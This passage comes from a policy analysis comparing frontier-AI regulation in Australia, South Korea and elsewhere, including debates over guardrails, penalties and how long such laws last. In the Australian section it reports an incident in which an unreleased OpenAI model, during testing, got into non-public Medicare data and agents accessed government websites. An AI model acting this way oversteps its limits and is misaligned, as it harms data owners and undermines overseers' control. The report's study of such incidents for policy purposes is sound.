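The evidence on the balance of opinion is better for the first round. The department reported that the "overwhelming view" in those submissions was that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. Respondents to a consultation on AI safety are probably more worried than the average voter, but the government had heard plenty of support for binding rules.

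### The Senate committee

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence tabled its report on 27 November 2024, with 13 recommendations to the government, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Labor senator Tony Sheldon as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as his deputy.

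The committee chose the third route, a dedicated act for the whole economy. It wanted the act to define high-risk AI by general principles, with a list of examples that named general-purpose models. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes the committee's reasons: the developers' secrecy, their market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material, and their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. These are good reasons to demand disclosure, but none concerns catastrophic risk. An act based on them might have made OpenAI describe its training data without requiring it to contain its agents.

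Senators McGrath and Reynolds of the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they accepted an AI act only as a "last resort", for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They argued that an act would hurt businesses when productivity growth was already close to zero. They also opposed classifying every use of AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk. But they were dissatisfied with existing laws too, and called the government's inaction on AI a "disgrace". The Greens and an independent senator, David Pocock, added separate comments.

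A year later, the government's policy was much closer to the dissent than to the report its own senator had signed. The Australian Government promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" in its formal reply, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

### Why the government dropped the guardrails

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan and stopped work on the guardrails. A change of minister might help explain this, since Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as industry minister in May. A change of government can't, because Labor won that month's election and stayed in power. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the decision gave business what it wanted. No deadline forced the decision, so the government had in effect abandoned the proposal.

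The government's first reason was that existing law was enough. Its plan, as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, said established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* cites a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones. It also lists enforceable online safety codes and a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent.

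The second reason was economic. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete. In 2024 the department had argued the opposite, that low public trust was slowing AI adoption and that regulation would speed it up. Both effects are plausible, and neither side had much evidence on which is larger. Trust has not recovered since. In an August 2026 survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

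AI policy abroad had also changed. In the 2024 paper, the government had defended the guardrails partly as a way to match the EU and the laws planned in Canada and Britain. By December 2025 Canada's bill had lapsed and Britain's was long overdue. These changes could have influenced ministers even if they didn't mention them.

Critics replied that the government was contradicting itself. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* quoted Shoebridge rejecting "glib assurances that pretend our existing laws are up to the task". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a major reversal, though they accepted that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal. Weatherall had served on the expert group behind the guardrails. IDM's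 *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported warnings from other legal and academic experts about automated decisions, while supporters praised the focus on innovation.

The critics had the stronger argument. In January 2024 the government found its existing laws inadequate, and less than two years later it was relying on them with most of the gaps unfilled. The Treasury review addresses only part of the problem, because consumer law protects people who buy an AI product but does little for someone whose computers an AI agent attacks. The guardrails may well have been too broad, since most uses of AI are harmless. That was a reason to propose a narrower law, which the government did not do until after the Medicare breach.

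### A safety institute instead

A week before the plan came out, the government announced the main new body, an Australian AI Safety Institute with A$30 million in funding. Hill (2025) reported that it would start work in early 2026. The institute would study advanced systems, share information about risks and advise ministers when laws needed updating. According to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, it would also be able to ensure that companies complied with Australian law. That law contained no specific safety duties for frontier developers, so the institute had little to check them against. Soon after the plan's release, the government dropped a permanent AI advisory body it had funded in the 2024 budget.

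### The return to mandatory rules

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI in July 2026 and created an Office of AI to coordinate the work. The law firm White & Case described this as a reversal of the previous policy and expected legislation in early 2027 (*Australian AI Update*).

The first version had little to do with frontier risk. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, its minimum contents were rules for data centers' power and water use and limits on training AI with Australian copyright material. A separate set of consumer priorities included a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design safe products. Data centers and copyright may have come first because organized groups, such as musicians and people worried about their electricity bills, are demanding action on them.

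### The Medicare breach

During an evaluation on 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model had been researching public medical spending, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month.

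The joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologized. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which is another reason to put the duty to report on developers rather than victims.

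If Australia had adopted the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline, counted from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 3 September, a week earlier than it did, even if it had found the breach on the last day of August. But no such deadline would have covered the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. To cover those weeks, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now does this in real time, and that it had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

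Kwon supported mandatory disclosure. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes him as saying, "The representatives of society need to make more decisions." Anthropic, which had found no similar breaches in Australia, was also open to such a law. Both companies had agreed to buy computing power from large data centers that were still awaiting approval, so they had reasons to please the government.

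### The plan of November 2026

On 10 November Albanese said that frontier AI companies would have to meet safety duties to operate in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the decision to the summer's hacking incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls at every stage of development, published safety frameworks and rapid incident reports. The table compares the plan with the guardrails.

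| | Guardrails of 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and users of high-risk AI, possibly all general-purpose models | Frontier companies operating in Australia |
| Legal route | Three options | New legislation |
| Enforcement | Depends on the route | New regulator with "significant penalties" |
| Incident reports to the government | Not among the ten | Mandatory |
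| Outside checks | Certification of compliance | Independent evaluation of models |
| Right to challenge an AI decision | Yes | Not mentioned |

The government had already promised an AI law in July, so the breach alone did not revive the case for one, but it did add frontier safety to the promised law. The old guardrails probably would not have prevented the incident or forced OpenAI to report it, since they were written for AI developed or used in Australia and the model was still unreleased. The new plan makes safety a condition of doing business in the country, which would let Australia regulate OpenAI's conduct in a test held elsewhere.

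Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Existing criminal law may not be enough, since Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. No court has tested that claim, because nobody had formally reported a crime and police had not investigated. If the claim is right, the government's main reason for dropping the guardrails was wrong in at least this case.

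The plan still lacks most of the details that would decide how well it works. The government has not published a draft bill, a definition of a frontier company precise enough to apply, or a start date. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to test the models. Even with enough testers, Australia could lose access to the models, as Britain did in 2026 when the US government temporarily stopped foreign bodies from examining the latest American ones. Albanese plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, at least three and a half years after Husic's first discussion paper.

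## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Act survived Yoon's removal and the election of a president from the rival party, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. As of December 2026, the government does not seem to have fined anyone under it.

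### Two attempts in the National Assembly

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which regulates telecoms and funds research, had wanted an AI law since 2019. During the Assembly's 2020–2024 term, members introduced eleven AI bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. The ministry had worked to keep the principle of "allow first, regulate later" in the text. Civil society groups attacked the principle, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The bill lapsed when the term ended.

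This history comes from Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU's approach and later worked on proposals to amend the Act. His account of the text is detailed, but his view of officials' motives is partly that of an adviser whose recommendation they didn't follow.

Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts five from Yoon's People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two introduced jointly. The science committee merged them on 26 November 2024, a week before the martial law declaration. The Assembly dropped the disputed principle, and "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term from Canada's AIDA, which was about to lapse.

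According to Park, ministry officials hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and that they had to include regulation to win over progressive lawmakers and activists. Committee members also liked the idea of passing the first AI law. Of the committee's twenty members, eleven were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology.

The bill reached the judiciary committee three days after the impeachment. The committee's chairman admitted that parts of it were unfinished but wanted to proceed "with the passenger doors open" and fix those parts by amendment. The full Assembly then passed the bill with "overwhelming bipartisan support", according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

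The crisis threatened this bill less than Trudeau's resignation threatened Canada's, because a South Korean president cannot dissolve the National Assembly, whose term runs until 2028. Yoon's impeachment therefore did not shorten the time lawmakers had to pass pending bills.

### What the Act contains

Most of the Act supports the AI industry. The current list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has 17 on developing AI technology and businesses, including articles on training data, data centers, start-ups and overseas expansion. Only six place duties on companies. The Act also gives the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, which the American, British and Canadian institutes lack.

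| Covered by the Act | Main duties | Reach in practice |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep human oversight and records | Very few uses so far |
| Generative AI | Tell users that a service uses AI and label its output | Companies that provide it, but not people who use it |
| Models above a compute threshold | Reduce risks, respond to accidents, report to the ministry | Some foreign models and no Korean ones |
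| Large foreign companies | Appoint a representative in South Korea | Companies that meet any one of several tests, such as a million Korean users |

The Act's definition of high-impact AI lists ten fields, including energy, medical devices, transport, hiring and loans, and lets the government add others by decree (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025). The ministry then narrowed the category through guidelines. AI used in hiring, for example, counts only if the process is fully automated. Officials said few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify.

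The labeling rules affect far more companies. Inside a chatbot or image generator, a logo on the screen is enough. Downloaded results need a mark that either people or machines can read, and realistic fakes need one that people can notice. But the Act doesn't apply to individual users, who make most deepfakes, and anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture.

The Act also gives oddly little protection to the people affected by AI decisions. Suppose a developer sells a fully automated hiring tool through a reseller to a bank, and the tool rejects an applicant. The EU's AI Act would put duties on the developer and the bank to protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the "user" they must protect is the bank. The main provision for the applicant is an assessment of effects on people's rights, which companies only have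 to make an effort to carry out.

The ministry read the Act this way to avoid burdening every business that uses AI and to avoid asking the Assembly for an amendment. Park thinks a court could reject the interpretation, since the guidelines don't bind judges. A bank can also protect itself through its contract with the seller, which a job applicant can't do.

### The duty on frontier models

The enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules under the Act, sets three conditions for the safety duty. A model must meet all of them:

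- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- its risks could have broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

In early 2026 only a few American models were likely to pass the first test. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models worldwide by the start of 2027 is a rough guide to how many might pass it now. The other two conditions would shorten the list, but nobody can give an exact number because they depend on officials' judgment.

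The condition about state-of-the-art technology is sensible because older models stop being covered as the field advances. But it could also release a developer from its duties for an old model that is still dangerous.

Because the threshold is in a decree, the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly, either lowering it or raising it until the duty applies to nobody.

Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and to send the ministry the results of this work. The article does not require an outside audit, set a deadline for reporting an accident or make release depend on passing a test. The minister decides how developers carry out their duties and what they submit, and could probably make the reporting stricter.

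Article 32 might not have applied to the escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, and OpenAI had not released the model that got into Australia's Medicare statistics, so the company could have argued that the Act did not cover a model it was still testing.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described South Korea as the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks before the South Korean act and is stricter about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

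### A fine of 30 million won

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. One test for whether a foreign company needs a Korean representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, and a company of that size takes in 30 million won every 16 minutes. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about half a minute. Canada's AIDA would have let a court fine that company up to $600 million.

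South Korea imposes large fines in other areas. Its privacy regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won in June 2026 for leaking the data of 37.55 million people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. The fine was more than 20,000 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. The government has since raised the limit for serious privacy violations from 3% of revenue to 10%.

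The ministry can also issue corrective or suspension orders. Suspending a popular service would cost a developer much more than the fine. But such a small fine would hardly persuade a large foreign company to obey an order, so orders would work mainly on companies that wanted to keep doing business in South Korea.

### From Yoon's government to Lee's

Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the June 2025 presidential election. His party already held a majority in the Assembly that had passed the Act, and Democratic Party members had sponsored most of the original bills.

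The most serious attempt to delay the Act also came from his party. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a former scientist who had sponsored one of the nineteen bills, proposed postponing enforcement for three years. The Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay, and her bill got too little support in committee. In July the ministry denied that it had decided to postpone enforcement.

The new government used the ministry's rules to soften the Act. In September 2025 it presented a draft decree based on "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) promised a grace period of at least a year for fines, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. During that time the ministry investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights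 abuses.

Lee's own advisers on the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy wrote in their AI action plan that the law's regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The council had considered postponing the Act, but settled for amendments after it took effect because of practical obstacles such as the need to consult the Assembly. It told the ministry to protect "affected persons" instead of "users", which would help the rejected job applicant, and to divide duties more clearly between developers, resellers and the businesses that use their products.

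Most of the amendments passed so far do not address frontier AI risk. The first, which the Assembly approved in December 2025, reorganized the council and encouraged public bodies to adopt AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Another will require publicly funded projects to share their AI training data from April 2027, with exceptions for trade secrets and personal information, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

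The pending bills address frontier risk more than the Act does. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendments introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This bill comes closer to addressing the failures of summer 2026 than anything in Article 32. Other bills would ease the labeling rules, for example by exempting color correction.

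Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the whole previous term. In guidelines adopted on 6 November, the council told ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. Adding provisions to the Act will make it harder to repeal. Defense and national security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation. The council also created a superintelligence task force, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the action plan.

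### Objections and the ministry's replies

Before the Act took effect, start-ups complained that it was too burdensome and that they were unprepared. The ministry's interpretation added to the burden for some of them by giving resellers, many of which are small, duties that the EU puts mainly on businesses using an AI system. The ministry responded with the grace period, detailed guidelines and a help desk.

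The replies have not cleared up the confusion. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the help desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. In October, a federation of large companies sent the ministry 19 requests for changes (조, *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*). The federation asked whether the duties apply to AI that a company builds for its own staff. It also asked that a company be responsible for the added risk if it turns an ordinary office tool into a safety-critical one. This is reasonable, since the original developer may not know about the change.

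Although some companies were unhappy, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) policy official praised the government for spending the first year on guidance instead of enforcement, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). The official praised the order of these steps, and AWS has an obvious reason to like a year without fines because it sells AI services.

The American think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) praises the act for combining strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute but warns that "blunt regulatory mandates" would undermine this approach. The warning seems overstated for the frontier duty, which requires little beyond what many developers already promise in their own safety frameworks.

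Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI, as the EU's does. When it took effect, they said it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The government described the Act as a way to prepare for risks, and the ministry said the high-impact rules were aimed at future risks. That explains why the rules cover so little today, but it doesn't answer the objection that they protect the wrong people. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering people affected by a system, but a recommendation gives a rejected applicant little protection. The president's council has since agreed with the critics on this point, and the ministry has formed a task force to prepare amendments.

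### Why the law lasted

One explanation is that both main parties had a stake in the Act. Both had sponsored bills, supported the Act during an impeachment, and are now trying to amend it rather than repeal it. At least four of the lawmakers behind the 2026 amendments, two from each party, had sponsored one of the original nineteen bills.

This probably explains the Act's passage better than its survival. The change of president was a fairly mild test of its durability, because power moved to the party that had sponsored most of the bills and already controlled the Assembly. The Act has not yet faced a government that opposed it from the start, as Biden's executive order did in January 2025.

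The other explanation is that the Act lasted because it requires so little. The fine is very small, the high-impact rules cover almost nothing yet, and no Korean company has a model large enough to fall under the frontier duty. Korean developers had no reason to oppose that duty, which is the part the largest companies in the United States would care about most. But Hwang proposed a three-year delay and the president's council considered one, which they would hardly have done if the whole Act had seemed trivial. The ministry also made the Act less demanding after it passed, by narrowing its scope in response to such pressure.

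The council's reasons for giving up on a delay suggest that the form of the law also mattered. Postponing the Act would have required the Assembly to pass another statute, while the ministry could write gentler rules by itself. Opponents of strict regulation could therefore get much of what they wanted without changing the Act. Statutes have the advantage of being hard to postpone, but the text and the support for industry lasted best, and the Act protects people less than many of its supporters intended.

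The ministry narrowed the frontier duty less than the other rules, and the duty remains untested. Enforcing it would mean confronting mostly American companies, and Park reports that the South Korean government already considers those companies' views carefully because of its alliance and trade with the United States. The frontier duty may therefore be the hardest to enforce once the grace period ends, even though it cost South Korea's own industry the least.

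## What separates the measures that lasted

The ten cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Case | Instrument | Duty on developers | Cross-party support | Political change it met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill | Heavy | Partial | New prime minister, same party | Lapsed, then abandoned |
| US: Senate AI forums and roadmap | Forum, framework document | None | Yes | New president and Senate majority, other party | No safety duty followed |
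| US: bills to test or license advanced models | Framework documents, bills | Heavy | Yes | New president (S. 5616); Democratic win in Congress (S. 2938) | S. 5616 lapsed; S. 2938 pending |
| US: AI safety institute and the defense act | Executive action, must-pass bill | Reporting only, under Biden's order | Yes | New president, other party | Order revoked; institute renamed with a new purpose; defense provisions in force |
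| UK: bill on the most powerful models | Promise of a bill | Light | Untested | New ministers and prime minister, same party | Apparently abandoned |
| Australia: mandatory guardrails | Consultation | Moderate | No | New minister, same party | Abandoned; new plan for frontier companies, no bill yet |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Statute | Light | Yes | New president, other party | In force, with a grace period for fines |
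| US: attempts to override state AI laws | Budget bill, executive order, framework document | None; would remove state duties | Little | Democratic win in Congress | Removed from bills; order in force |
| US: FRONTIER Act | Bill | Heavy | Yes | Democratic win in Congress | Pending |
| US: other bills of 2026 | Bills | From lawsuits to a ban | Some | Democratic win in Congress | Pending |

Only South Korea has a national statute that imposes safety duties on frontier developers in general. The American, British and Canadian testing institutes have also lasted, though they can't compel developers to do anything.

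### Research on why laws and programs last

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied how often US federal programs ended or changed form as they aged. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, gave their main figures on a Niskanen Center podcast. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4–5% chance of ending or changing form, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. Over the decade, the chance of ending or changing form adds up to between 34% (1 − 0.96^10) and 40% (1 − 0.95^10). About 15% of programs end within 20 years, but those that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

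Repeals are rare. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes a study in which he and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Part of the reason is that sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win votes, while sponsors of a plain repeal have little to offer because it only restores the old policy. Groups that benefit from the law will also fight to keep it. Repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years, especially when a united party has just won Congress after a long time out of power. In a 2015 article for LSE, they added that repeals become less likely as the House and Senate move further apart.

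Congress can also amend a law, which may strengthen or weaken it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress amends some major laws soon after passage and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. According to a grant report on their later work, reproduced by Grantome, laws also last longer when they are less complex and less divisive.

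In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studied reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. He argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and create their own supporters. For example, companies that invest on the assumption that a law will stay have a reason to defend it.

Whether a measure lasts also depends on when its costs and benefits arrive. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts Patashnik's example of a 1988 Medicare reform that made older Americans start paying premiums immediately for benefits they would get later. Their protests led Congress to repeal it.

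All of this research starts with a law or program that already exists, and most of the ten cases never reached that stage. The research is therefore a better guide to what would happen to a frontier AI law once it passed than to why so few have passed.

### Statutes and other instruments

The simplest explanation is that only statutes last. South Korea's Act survived an impeachment and a change of president, whereas Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office.

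The British institute is the best counterexample. It has no statutory basis, but it has survived a change of governing party and is much better funded than its American counterpart. The Pentagon's steering committee on artificial general intelligence does have a statutory basis, but there is no public sign that it has ever met.

A legislature can also weaken a statute without repealing it. Ragusa points out that Congress can amend a law, stop funding it or fail to renew it. When Republicans couldn't repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, they cut its penalty for going without insurance to $0. South Korea's grace period for fines has a similar but temporary effect.

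The source of a program's money may matter as much as its legal form. On the same Niskanen Center podcast, Stuart Kasdin said that programs are more likely to survive if they work through the tax code or are entitlements, which pay out automatically to anyone who qualifies. The American testing center doesn't work through the tax code and isn't an entitlement, and a statute of its own wouldn't have changed that.

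A statute therefore mainly protects a measure's legal force. The funding and the original purpose need other protection.

### Support from both parties

Both of South Korea's main parties sponsored versions of the AI Basic Act, so neither had much reason to attack it later. Ragusa and Birkhead's research gives this explanation some support. According to Patashnik's summary, a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to be targeted for repeal than one backed by half of each party, regardless of their vote totals.

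Bipartisan sponsorship has not been enough to pass AI bills in the United States. S. 5616, S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all had sponsors from both parties, and none has become law. Two sponsors from different parties can draw a lot of attention to a bill, but they can't schedule a committee vote or deliver the sixty votes it would usually need in the Senate.

Support from both parties may also have a drawback after a law passes, because it can make amendment more likely. Maltzman and Shipan's finding about diverse coalitions concerns amendment, while Ragusa and Birkhead's concerns repeal, so both can be true. A mixed coalition often settles on a text that few of its members like, so they keep trying to change it, but neither side wants to lose it altogether. This is roughly what has happened in South Korea, where lawmakers keep proposing amendments to the Act but neither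 main party is trying to repeal it.

A frontier law passed in Washington in 2027 would probably have a similar future, because Democrats will control Congress and a Republican will still be president. According to Maltzman's own grant report, also on Grantome, Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government. If the law resembled the FRONTIER Act, with its three tiers of developer and two kinds of outside assessor, its complexity would make early amendment even more likely.

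That might not be a bad thing, since only Congress could lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds if smaller models became dangerous.

### Must-pass bills

Congress has put many AI provisions into its defense acts but has passed no separate bill on frontier safety, so attaching a measure to a must-pass bill can work.

But the moratorium on state AI laws, the institute's bill and the Gain AI Act all failed as additions to must-pass bills, because each had determined opponents. This approach seems to work best for measures without powerful opponents, though the proposed chip controls could become an exception.

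Getting into a must-pass bill is also a poor guide to how long a measure will last. The Pentagon's steering committee, for example, has to close at the end of 2027. LSE reports that laws made for war are often repealed soon after the war ends. Chip controls aren't war measures, but they could become similarly vulnerable if relations with China improved.

### Light duties

Another possibility is that measures last because companies barely notice them, as with South Korea's tiny fines and the institutes' voluntary tests.

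Imposing only a light duty on companies is evidently not enough for a measure to survive. The strongest example is Labour's promised bill, which would have required little more than the companies were already doing and still never appeared. The American institute's bill would have required nothing of companies, and it lapsed as well.

No national legislature among the ten cases has enacted a heavy duty for frontier developers, so it is harder to say whether such a duty would cause a measure to fail. Australia's return to mandatory rules after the Medicare breach suggests that governments can change their minds about imposing them.

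Supporters who weaken a bill to get it passed may also make it easier to undo. Scheffler (2024) argues that this partly explains why the Affordable Care Act is now much more modest than the law Obama signed. He calls the problem "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs". The FRONTIER Act may involve a similar tradeoff because its verification duty starts late. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to attack the duty before anyone has seen it work.

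### Organized groups that benefit

Patashnik thinks organized groups matter more in the long run than the polls when a law passes. Voters often have no settled opinion on a complicated policy, but an affected company knows exactly what it gains or loses.

Frontier safety laws are poorly placed to last. Patashnik and Kent Weaver of Georgetown University consider it a warning sign when a policy spreads its benefits thinly and puts large, immediate costs on a small group. A law that makes a few developers pay to reduce everyone's risk of catastrophe closely fits that description. Patashnik also says it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slow the spread of disease. If a developer prevents a pandemic by securing its model, the people who would have died won't know they benefited.

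South Korea's Act avoids this problem by putting support for the AI industry in the same statute as the safety duties. Companies that dislike the duties still have a reason to keep the Act. But they could ask lawmakers to keep the support and drop the duties, so the Act is more likely to last than the duties that protect the public.

Attempts to override state AI laws are the best counterexample. Technology companies are organized and well funded, and the president agreed with them, but the override still failed in the Senate and was then left out of the defense bill. Trump's executive order has not delivered all they wanted either. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* lists that review among several parts of the order that had stalled by May.

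The companies' opponents were organized too. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors, civil society groups and lawmakers from both parties objected to the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI.

Even a group that benefits from a law can't always protect it. In early 2025, Ragusa thought the clean energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their speaker not to repeal the act's tax credits "prematurely". Congress cut back many of those credits that July, in the budget bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium.

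A frontier law could still create some supporters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verification organizations would depend on the law for their income. Developers that had already paid for monitoring and audits might also want their competitors to bear the same costs. But the verification organizations would be a small lobby with few clients, and they might fight harder for their fees than for strict standards.

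Patashnik suggests that drafters put short time limits on programs that will quickly gain strong supporters, because those supporters will get them renewed. Programs with scattered beneficiaries should last at least a decade. Broadband Breakfast reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft put a three-year limit on its frontier safety duties, which is nearly the opposite of what he suggests for programs whose beneficiaries are scattered. The draft's freeze on state laws had the same limit, so companies that wanted to renew the freeze might have had to accept the safety duties as part of the deal, but Congress could have renewed one without the other. By Patashnik's reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's permanent duties are better.

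### A new party or a new priority

In Canada, Britain and Australia, the party that had proposed the measure gave it up while still in government. Most of the research is about what happens when the people who passed a law lose power. That is a real danger, as Biden's order shows, but it doesn't explain these three failures.

This difference matters because parties do very little to protect their own unfinished measures. Ragusa argues that parties defend the laws they have passed because those laws become part of their reputation. Canada's Liberals had no such stake in a bill that had never left committee. They could abandon it by doing nothing, without a vote.

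Some in South Korea's Democratic Party also wanted to postpone the AI Basic Act, but that would have required another statute. Putting a measure in statute may protect it especially well when a government merely loses interest, since the government will rarely spend much time on repeal.

A change of governing party can also be less of a threat to a measure than it seems. This was true for the British institute and South Korea's Act, because neither new government had opposed the measure from the start.

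Priorities can also shift towards regulation without an election. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties in January 2025, but by early May 2026 his administration was considering whether some frontier models should need government clearance before release. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new products, according to National Law Review. A clearance requirement would have been far stricter than anything in Biden's order, but it would also have rested on an executive order, so Trump or a later president could have dropped it just as quickly.

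### Delay inside the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has survived, but the EU has postponed some of its main duties. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted the Act in 2024. Most of its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then, amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were postponed from August 2027 to August 2028.

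The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, about 30,000 times the maximum in South Korea.

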